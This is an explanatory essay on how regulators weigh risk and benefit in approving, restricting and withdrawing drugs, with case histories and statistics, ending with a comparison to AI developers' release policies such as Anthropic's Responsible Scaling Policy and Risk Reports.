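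A drug's sponsor begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and must wait 30 days before starting the trials. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and is mainly used to find side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients who have the disease. Phase 3, with several hundred to several thousand patients, provides most of the evidence for approval. An ethics board must approve the study, and participants must give informed consent.

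The FDA can stop this process with a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. It can impose a hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the researchers are not qualified, or if the sponsor has provided too little information to assess the risks. The FDA can therefore stop a trial for lack of evidence before anyone takes the drug. In the later phases, it can also stop a trial whose design is too poor to meet its objectives, because participants would be taking a risk for nothing.

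These rules are largely a response to thalidomide. While Kelsey was holding up the application, Merrell gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and they passed it to some 20,000 patients, many of whom did not know it was experimental. The law at the time controlled the sale of new drugs much better than their testing, so a company could expose thousands of people to a drug it was not allowed to sell.

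Even a very small trial can go badly wrong. In March 2006 researchers in London gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, in quick succession, at a tiny fraction of the dose monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The trial's small size limited the injuries to six people, and waiting a day after the first injection would probably have limited them to one. European regulators later advised leaving a gap between doses for the first few volunteers.

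### What a trial with no injuries can rule out

Even if 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the drug may still cause it, because a rare harm may by chance not occur in a group that size.

If each patient has a chance *p* of liver failure, the chance that *n* patients all avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually look for the highest value of *p* that would still produce no cases at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives a value of *p* very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After no cases in 3,000 patients, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but the trial can't rule out a lower rate.

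The table applies the rule to trials of roughly the size found in each phase, assuming that no participant has suffered the harm.

| Phase | People taking the drug | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of seeing no case if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 10 | 97% |
| 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

At a rate just under 1 in 1,000, almost 1,000 of every million people who take the drug after approval could suffer liver failure. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sponsor would need a trial of 30,000 patients with no cases. Few sponsors could afford such a trial for an ordinary drug, and patients would have to wait longer for the drug. The FDA accepts that some uncertainty about rare, serious side effects is inevitable when it decides whether to approve a drug. It can require further studies after approval and restrict how doctors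 use the drug.

The rule of three also assumes that the trial's participants resemble later patients, that the harm appears before the trial ends, and that researchers recognise it. Each assumption can fail. Older patients with several illnesses may react differently, and no trial of ordinary length would have linked DES to cancer in patients' daughters. The rule also doesn't work when a harm is already common among the patients, as death is in resistant tuberculosis, because cases will occur during the trial whether or not the drug causes them. Researchers then have to compare two groups, and detecting a small difference between them usually takes many more people.

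### Approving a bad drug or refusing a good one

A regulator can err by approving a useless or harmful drug (a Type I error) or by refusing a good one (a Type II error). For a trial of a given size, demanding stronger evidence makes Type I errors less likely and Type II errors more likely. The FDA could avoid every harmful approval by refusing every drug, but it would then refuse every good drug too.

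Wrongly approving a drug and wrongly refusing one have different political consequences. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide can expect to answer to Congress and to the victims' families, whereas people who die for lack of a drug seldom know that it would have saved them. AIDS activists did know which drugs might help them, and in October 1988 they blockaded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. That month the agency issued special rules for drugs to treat life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. The Code of Federal Regulations still requires reviewers to apply several grounds for refusal differently to drugs developed under those rules.

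Researchers usually design a trial so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work, whatever the disease. They recruit enough patients to give an effective drug an 80% or 90% chance of success. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, although it can accept one with supporting evidence. If the two trials are independent, a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both.

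*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the approval threshold that would minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, that threshold would give a useless drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing, roughly ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, the chance would be 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than usual.

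An earlier version of the research, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows how the calculation works. It begins by giving each mistake a cost in health rather than money. The cost of refusing an effective drug depends on the severity of the disease, which they estimated for the United States in 2010 as:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

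The years with disability are weighted by how bad the condition is, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Approving a useless drug harms patients through its side effects. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated this harm in a similar way from national figures on injuries caused by medical treatment, and got 0.07 per patient, whatever the disease. Wrongly refusing a pancreatic cancer drug is therefore about ten times as harmful as wrongly approving one.

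The trial produces a score, *z*, which measures how much better the treated patients did than the others, relative to the variation one would expect by chance. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and an effective drug has a higher average, *d*, which grows with the size of the trial. The regulator approves the drug if its score is above a cut-off. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that the drug was as likely to be effective as useless before the trial. With *R* as the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the cost of a wrong approval, the cut-off that causes the least expected harm is:

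cut-off = *d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ln(*R*) is 0 and the cut-off is halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and an effective one. If wrong refusals do more harm, the cut-off is lower. In the pancreatic cancer trial, *d* is about 2.83 and *R* is a little over 10, so the cut-off falls from the halfway point of 1.42 to 0.59. A useless drug will score above 0.59 by luck about 28% of the time.

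The calculation chooses the size of the trial too. A larger trial separates good drugs from bad ones more reliably, but it gives a useless drug to more participants and makes every other patient wait longer for a good one. Waiting is worse when the disease is deadly, so the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of approval for a useless drug |
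|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The main conclusion, that regulators should demand less proof for deadlier diseases, is convincing, but the exact percentages are much less so. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if a pancreatic cancer drug starts with a 60% chance of being effective instead of 50%, the best error rate jumps from 27.9% to 51.2%. A rate above 50% means a cut-off below zero, so the regulator would approve some drugs even when the treated patients did slightly worse than the others. A public agency would probably struggle to defend that decision, and sponsors would probably overstate their drugs' chances if approval depended on them.

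The model also treats the supply of drugs as fixed. If more than a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs could be approved, companies would have good reason to test more of them, and the assumption that a drug has an even chance of working would soon be too optimistic. Approval might also make it harder to find out which drugs work, since patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which half the participants receive a placebo.

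The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence about how likely a drug is to work. The first approach it proposes for designing such trials is to calibrate them to the Type I error rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, calls this discouraging. A regulator could adopt Bayesian methods and still use the same threshold for every disease.

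The figure of 0.07 matters as much as the severity of the disease. It is an average for ordinary medical injuries to patients, so it leaves out catastrophic side effects and any harm to other people. If a wrong approval did ten times as much damage, the best error rate for the same pancreatic cancer trial would fall from 28% to about 8%. If it did a hundred times as much, the rate would be about 1.4%, stricter than the usual 2.5% even though pancreatic cancer is the deadliest disease in the table. That much damage would amount to seven deaths for every patient treated, which is possible only if the drug also kills people who never took it.

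## Restricting or withdrawing a drug already on sale

Some side effects are too rare to appear in a trial of 3,000 patients, so doctors discover them only after the FDA has approved the drug. The agency can then restrict how the drug is sold or withdraw its approval. In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval at once.

### Drugs that companies may sell only under restrictions

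A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a set of conditions for selling a dangerous drug. Congress created these strategies in 2007, and the FDA can impose one when it approves a drug, or later if new safety information emerges. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* allows this only if the strategy is necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Officials must consider how many people are likely to take the drug and for how long, how serious their disease is, and how much the drug is expected to help them. They must also consider how serious the side effects are, how common the same problems already are among such patients, and whether the active ingredient is new.

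Some strategies only require the company to give patients a leaflet or write to doctors. The FDA can impose stricter controls, called elements to assure safe use, only on an effective drug that it could not otherwise approve or would otherwise withdraw. If the drug is already on sale, the agency must also find that leaflets and letters are not enough. The controls have to address a specific serious risk named on the label, and they may include:

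- special training or certification for doctors who prescribe the drug;
- certification for pharmacies and clinics that dispense it;
- dispensing only in certain places, such as hospitals;
- evidence that it is safe to dispense the drug, such as a laboratory test result;
- monitoring of each patient;
- a registry of everyone who takes the drug.

The FDA therefore compares restricted sale with no sale. It can't add these controls to a drug that is acceptable without them merely to make it a little safer. The controls also must not unduly burden patients, particularly those who have life-threatening diseases or live far from a clinic. After 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, the company has to report on whether the strategy is working.

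The FDA can loosen the controls as evidence accumulates. It did so in 2016 for mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The agency cut the number of required clinic visits from three to one, let nurse practitioners prescribe the drug, and stopped requiring prescribers to report serious side effects other than deaths. In 2023 it dropped the rule that patients must collect the drug in person, and Louisiana is suing over that change.

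Tightening the controls can be slow. In that lawsuit, the FDA's *Federal Defendants’ Supplemental Brief* (2026) explained that a company may have 120 days to propose changes to its strategy, and the agency then has 180 days to act on them. The FDA can move faster, but that depends largely on whether the company cooperates.

### Withdrawal and emergency suspension

Under section 355(e) of title 21, the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if experience shows that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, considered together with the old, means that the drug "is not shown to be safe" for its approved use. The Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938) lists other grounds, including a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and an untrue statement in the company's application.

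The phrase "not shown to be safe" leaves much of the burden of proof on the company even after approval. In *Rhone-Poulenc v. FDA* (1980), a federal appeals court applied nearly identical wording to DES, a drug farmers gave cattle to make them grow faster. The FDA first had to produce new evidence that raised serious questions about the drug's safety, and the manufacturers then had to show that it was safe.

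Before the FDA withdraws a drug's approval, the company is entitled to notice and the chance of a hearing, and it can usually keep selling the drug in the meantime. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, because a large trial had found no benefit. The agency did not end the approval until April 2023.

When a delay like that would be too dangerous, the secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. This requires a finding of "an imminent hazard to the public health", and the secretary can't delegate the decision to the FDA. Joseph Califano, whose department was then called Health, Education and Welfare, made such a finding in July 1977 about phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a lethal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. Judge Corcoran, in a *Memorandum and Order* on the case,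 lists what Califano considered:

1. how severe the harm might be while ordinary withdrawal proceedings continued;
2. how likely that harm was;
3. how risky it would be for current patients to stop taking the drug, given the other treatments available;
4. how likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal;
5. whether the government could protect the public in some other way.

FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 people a month. Ordinary proceedings would take another six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people might die. Its death rate was 5 to 80 times that of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients even when doctors used them properly.

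Seven doctors and six of their patients asked Corcoran to block the suspension. They argued that much of the evidence was old, so the hazard could hardly be imminent. He refused because the law allowed a suspension if serious harm was substantially likely before the proceedings could end, even without a sudden crisis. Califano had given patients 90 days to change treatments and set up a limited supply for the few for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risk. Corcoran found both arrangements reasonable.

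In 1984 Secretary Margaret Heckler refused to make the same finding about phenylbutazone and a related painkiller, and asked for stronger labels instead. Both drugs could cause fatal blood disorders, and the FDA's best estimate was 16 deaths per million users, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. Heckler compared this with about 20 per million for penicillin and 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin. Corcoran's figures for phenformin are about twice as high, but 16 is well below either range.

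These comparisons come closer to a numerical limit than most drug decisions do, but they are only a rough guide. A risk that is acceptable when penicillin treats a dangerous infection may not be acceptable when a painkiller treats a sore shoulder. FDA staff recommended a further review of whether the painkillers were justified for milder conditions.

No secretary appears to have used the imminent-hazard power against a drug since phenformin. But in August 2025 the FDA used a similar power over vaccines to suspend the licence for Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) reports that some recipients had developed an illness resembling chikungunya, and that the agency acted one day after the manufacturer failed to say it would voluntarily stop distribution.

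The FDA usually just asks a company to stop selling a drug. In April 2020, for example, it asked every manufacturer of the heartburn drug ranitidine to withdraw its products. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. It attributes 88 removals to manufacturers and 78 to the FDA, though the division is approximate. It counts the painkiller rofecoxib as an FDA ban, for instance, although its manufacturer withdrew it.

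A company that stops selling a drug for commercial reasons normally keeps its approval and can bring the drug back fairly easily, but a company whose approval the FDA has withdrawn must submit the drug for a new review.

### How much doubt justifies withdrawal in Europe

Article 116 of the EU's 2001 directive on medicines requires authorities to suspend, revoke or change a drug's authorisation if the drug is harmful, does not work, or has risks that outweigh its benefits. The main judgment on how much evidence they need to do so concerned a group of appetite suppressants.

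In 1996 the European Commission limited these obesity drugs to three months' use because longer use carried serious risks, but it accepted that they worked well enough to stay on sale. In March 2000 it ordered their withdrawal. Its expert committee had received no useful new data since 1996, but medical opinion had changed, and specialists now expected an obesity drug to keep weight off in the long term.

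In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals. It held that the Commission had no power to order them and that the change of opinion would not have justified them anyway. Regulators may apply a stricter standard to a drug already on sale only if new data support the change, or if they acknowledge in detail that they previously misjudged the evidence.

The court was much less demanding about the strength of new evidence. The full judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, puts the burden of proof on the regulator once a drug has been authorised. The regulator needs solid evidence that raises serious doubts about the drug's safety or effectiveness, and those doubts must make the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable, but it doesn't have to settle the scientific question. Regulators may consider only public health, not the company's financial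 interests.

The rule about new data gives companies some protection against changes in medical fashion and keeps treatments available to patients who rely on them. But a regulator that was too lenient must find new evidence or admit a mistake before it can withdraw a drug, even one that nobody would approve today. The Commission lost its appeal in the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2003) only because it had exceeded its powers, so the higher court did not rule on the test for withdrawal.

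A French ruling of January 2010 about the anti-inflammatory gel Ketum seems harder to reconcile with *Artegodan*. In *Application of the precautionary principle*, Soulier (2010) interprets it to mean that regulators must consider the economic consequences of withdrawing a drug when the science is uncertain. The EU has since rewritten its medicines legislation. The new rules start on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), and a transition period will last until 2028.

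### Dangerous drugs that returned

In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, the drug Frances Kelsey had kept off the market, for a painful complication of leprosy. Its manufacturer, Celgene, had to register every doctor, pharmacy and patient. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacies could supply only 28 days' worth at a time. The drug was still as dangerous to a fetus, but the danger was now well understood, and doctors could prevent harm by making sure that no pregnant woman took it.

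A warning alone would probably not have been enough. Doctors in South America had continued to prescribe thalidomide for leprosy with looser controls, and researchers identified 34 affected babies born there after 1965.

Alosetron, a treatment for women with irritable bowel syndrome, went on sale in the United States in early 2000. By November the FDA had reviewed 49 reports of ischaemic colitis, in which poor blood supply damages the bowel, and 21 of severe constipation. At least three of these patients died. Glaxo Wellcome withdrew the drug that month, but patients who had benefited from it campaigned for its return. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it back at a lower starting dose, for women with severe symptoms who had not responded to other treatments. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement acknowledging the risks.

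The decision seems reasonable for these women. Irritable bowel syndrome is rarely fatal, so a small risk of death is hard to justify for mild symptoms, but someone who can't leave home because of severe diarrhoea may sensibly accept it.

The FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis in November 2004, after trials showed it cut relapses by about two-thirds. Its manufacturers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales three months later because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. Researchers then examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found only one more case, so they estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000.

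The FDA let natalizumab return to the market in June 2006. Only registered centres could give the monthly infusion, and a nurse had to check the patient for new symptoms before each one. These checks could catch PML early but couldn't prevent it, and the risk was higher than estimated. By February 2012 doctors around the world had confirmed 212 cases among about 99,600 patients, or roughly 2 in 1,000.

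Regulators learned much more about which patients were at risk. PML comes from a common virus, and a blood test can show whether someone has been exposed to it. The estimated risk was below 1 in 10,000 for patients with no sign of exposure. It was about 11 in 1,000 for those who had been exposed, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs, and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could then reserve the drug mainly for people at low risk, or stop treatment before the risk rose. This was possible partly because the companies had tracked patients.

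Thalidomide, alosetron and natalizumab all offered a substantial benefit to patients whom doctors could identify in advance. It was also possible to control who received each drug, although control was much tighter for natalizumab, which was infused at registered centres, than for alosetron tablets. The harm was also easy to recognise. PML is so rare in otherwise healthy people that a case in someone taking natalizumab immediately raises suspicion of the drug, so the companies and the FDA could tell how often it was the cause. None of these conditions is sufficient for a drug to return, but it is hard to see how restrictions could work without them.

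When regulators can separate patients by both risk and benefit, they can withdraw a drug from one group and keep it available to another, as they did with the gene therapy Elevidys. Sarepta Therapeutics sells it for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. In 2025 two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. In June Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for patients who couldn't walk. In July the FDA asked it to stop all shipments, and Sarepta refused, then agreed a few days later. Within a week the agency said that supplies for patients who could walk might resume. In November it limited the approved use to patients who could walk and added its strongest type of warning, for liver failure.

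There was some reason to distinguish the two groups. The dose depends on body weight, so older and heavier patients receive more of the virus that carries the gene. The evidence of benefit was also especially weak for patients who couldn't walk, though it was not strong for the others either, since the main trial, in boys who could still walk, had missed its primary goal. In July 2025 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against approving the therapy even for patients who could walk.

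### When the harm resembles ordinary illness

Merck launched rofecoxib in 1999 as Vioxx, which relieved arthritis pain with less risk of stomach bleeding than older drugs. A large trial published the next year found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later comparison with a placebo resolved the dispute. In up to three years of treatment, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo.

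Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate depends on applying trial results to a much larger and more varied population, but even the lower figure is far greater than the harm from alosetron.

A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack on rofecoxib had little reason to suspect the drug, because many elderly people have heart attacks anyway. Rofecoxib caused about one additional event for every 64 people in the trial. This harm was far more common than PML among natalizumab patients, but much harder to notice. Rofecoxib was also an ordinary tablet that millions of people took for common complaints.

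Some patients might still have benefited from rofecoxib, particularly those prone to stomach bleeding but at low risk of heart disease. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 to allow it back on the market, but Merck never relaunched it. By then doctors could choose among many other painkillers, including the related drug celecoxib, which stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The case for restricted use is much better for haemophilia than for arthritis in general, because people with haemophilia often have painful joints and ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs can cause them dangerous bleeding. A small company, Tremeau, has since tried to revive rofecoxib for these patients.

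Regulators faced a similar problem with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and found that patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The result was uncertain because it depended on only 158 heart attacks, in trials that mostly hadn't been designed to study them.

In July 2010, twelve members of an FDA advisory panel wanted to withdraw the drug, ten wanted restrictions and stronger warnings, seven stronger warnings alone, and three no change. On 23 September the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending the drug, while the FDA restricted it to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines.

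The two agencies had much the same evidence but disagreed about whether anyone should still take the drug. The European committee found no further measure that would reduce the risk to the heart. The FDA thought a small group of patients might have no good alternative, and its restrictions let those patients decide with their doctors whether to take it.

In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone after an independent re-examination of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack or death than with standard diabetes drugs. The EU did not bring the drug back. The new evidence doesn't show that the FDA made the better decision in 2010, because regulators didn't have it then. Patients also lost little, because they had many other treatments. The restrictions made a possible mistake easier to correct, although few doctors wanted to prescribe the drug again by the time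 the FDA lifted them.

### Harm from abuse of a drug

Opana ER was a slow-release form of the opioid oxymorphone. People could crush the original tablets and snort them, so in 2012 its manufacturer, Endo, introduced a version that was harder to crush. Some users began dissolving and injecting it instead. In 2015 shared needles led to an HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, a rural area that normally had only a handful of new cases a year. Health officials eventually linked more than 200 infections to the outbreak.

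In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling the opioid Opana ER, and Endo agreed the next month. This was the first time the agency had tried to have an opioid taken off the market because of the public health consequences of abuse. An advisory panel had voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and it did not have to find the drug unsafe for patients who took it as prescribed.

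Restrictions on prescribing might have reduced the supply reaching people who injected the drug, but they would not have affected tablets that patients had already sold or thieves had stolen. Pain patients also had other opioids available. Generic versions of the older, crushable tablets remained on sale, which made the removal less decisive. Endo's safeguard had replaced one form of abuse with a more dangerous one, and regulators could discover this only by studying what people did with the new tablets.

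### The evidence behind withdrawals

The largest review of these decisions is by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization records, medical databases and reference books for drugs withdrawn because of side effects between 1950 and 2014. They excluded herbal and over-the-counter products, and drugs withdrawn only for commercial reasons. For each drug, they recorded the strongest evidence available before its first withdrawal:

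| Strongest evidence | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of several studies | 6 | 1% |
| Randomised trial | 27 | 6% |
| Study comparing groups without random assignment | 43 | 9% |
| Case reports or similar evidence | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning about how the drug works, including animal studies | 56 | 12% |

Case reports describe what happened to particular patients, usually without a comparison group. They can be persuasive when the harm is unusual, as PML is, but would have been nearly useless for detecting heart attacks from rofecoxib. Reliance on them seems to have fallen. Among withdrawn drugs, they were the main evidence against 85% of those launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group has only 26 drugs.

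The same pattern appears among diet drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* identified 25 that were withdrawn between 1964 and 2009, about 80% of them based on case reports.

These figures show that regulators and companies often acted without proof from a trial, but not how often they were right to. Finding that out would require a comparison with drugs that drew similar reports but stayed on sale. Many of those drugs may have been harmless, or many may have kept injuring people.

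Withdrawal was often slow. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to the first withdrawal was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Among these newer drugs, reports of side effects began to appear sooner after launch, but the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten.

Countries also reached very different decisions. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Withdrawals were less common in Africa than on any other continent, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute partly to weaker regulators and poorer monitoring. Some of the difference may arise simply because a country can't withdraw a drug that nobody sold there. But the rosiglitazone decisions suggest that regulators with ample resources can disagree too.

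### Whether restrictions reduce harm

The evidence on REMS programmes is surprisingly poor for a scheme that allows companies to sell drugs the FDA would otherwise ban. In 2013 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed assessments of 49 programmes and found that only seven had met all their goals. Nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked some of the information the FDA had asked for, so the agency often could not tell whether the other programmes had protected patients.

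Isotretinoin, the acne drug in the Nebraska case about Accutane, can cause severe birth defects. In 2006 a national programme called iPLEDGE began requiring registration, pregnancy tests and contraception. Researchers at the Kaiser Permanente health system in California compared it with the looser programme it had replaced. Pregnancies among women taking the drug fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. The study can't show how many pregnancies there would have been with no programme, but it gives little reason to think the stricter requirements helped much.

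A programme for fast-acting fentanyl failed more obviously, because registration recorded the sales but did not ensure that the drug went to the right people. These products are meant for cancer patients whose bodies are already used to opioids, because the same dose can kill someone who isn't used to them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2019 that, in insurance records examined for the programme, between about a third and just over half of the patients prescribed these products were not already tolerant of opioids.

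The results for alosetron were better, but still mixed. After it returned to the market, ischaemic colitis continued at a rate of about one case for every 1,000 years of treatment, while serious complications of constipation became less common. Doctors and patients could stop the drug when constipation appeared, but ischaemic colitis tends to come on suddenly.

Restrictions can also do harm. Clozapine is often the only drug that works for people with severe schizophrenia, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. For years, pharmacies could not dispense it unless doctors had reported regular blood counts, and some patients lost access because of missed tests or paperwork. In 2025 the FDA ended the reporting requirement but still instructed doctors to monitor patients' blood.

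## What developers' policies and AI laws say about withholding a model

Most rules about withholding AI models take one of two forms. A threshold rule bars release unless the developer brings the risk below a set level, however useful the model is. A balancing rule allows release if the benefits justify the remaining risk. The FDA uses a balancing rule for drugs, which allowed it to approve bedaquiline for patients with no other treatment even though more people had died with the drug than without it.

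Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and its developer can't reduce that risk. A threshold rule with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would keep the model off the market even if it would help to cure malaria, while a rule that balances risks against benefits might allow it. A trivial chatbot with a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of causing the same disaster would pass the threshold, but a balancing rule might still block it because its benefits are too small to justify the risk.

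A threshold is easier for outsiders to check, because they don't have to agree on the value of a cure. But it is hard to choose a sensible limit without considering what people would lose if models above it were never released. The leading developers' policies name a capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and require adequate safeguards for a model that has it, but the developers haven't set limits like 1 in 10,000.

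### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund write that it was the first policy of its kind and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

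The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy tied its restrictions to capability thresholds. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made this exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

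Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. It separates what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low from what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do. The two lists are similar for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of biological weapon. Anthropic will keep the filters and access controls it already has.

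What Anthropic recommends to developers and what it plans to do itself differ much more for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that using or stealing them won't make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse its AI development, test its models' behaviour, and publish what it finds. Anthropic could carry out this plan and still be unable to make that strong argument.

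Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

### What the current policy requires

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Staff estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, both for each kind of threat and overall. In a "risk-benefit determination", the company must then say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, explain why. The policy doesn't list which benefits count or provide a scale for comparing them with the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.

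Risk Reports don't accompany each release, which is odd for a rule about releasing models. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but it can leave the discussion of benefits to the periodic report. It could therefore sell a model for several months before explaining why the model was worth the risk. The policy doesn't expressly forbid releasing a model whose benefits don't justify its risks, though it would be awkward for the company to publish that finding and keep selling the model.

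Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, it must add four things to the report:

- a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors;
- an explanation of how the comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its existing models or building better ones;
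- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint directors, must also approve the report. Otherwise, the two executives could approve it themselves and only notify both bodies. But Anthropic itself judges whether the industry-wide risk is high and how much the comparison mattered, so it has some control over whether the stricter procedure applies.

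Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

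If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it does. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay.

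Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Nor does either require Anthropic to delay if it can't tell what its competitors have. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't require the company to do so.

### How Anthropic weighed risk and benefit in August 2026

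Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. It also covers an internal model called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. The main threats it examines are misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, reproduces much of the report's reasoning.

Misalignment, in Anthropic's definition, covers anything going on inside a model that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The company divided it into misalignment it knew about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind:

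risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

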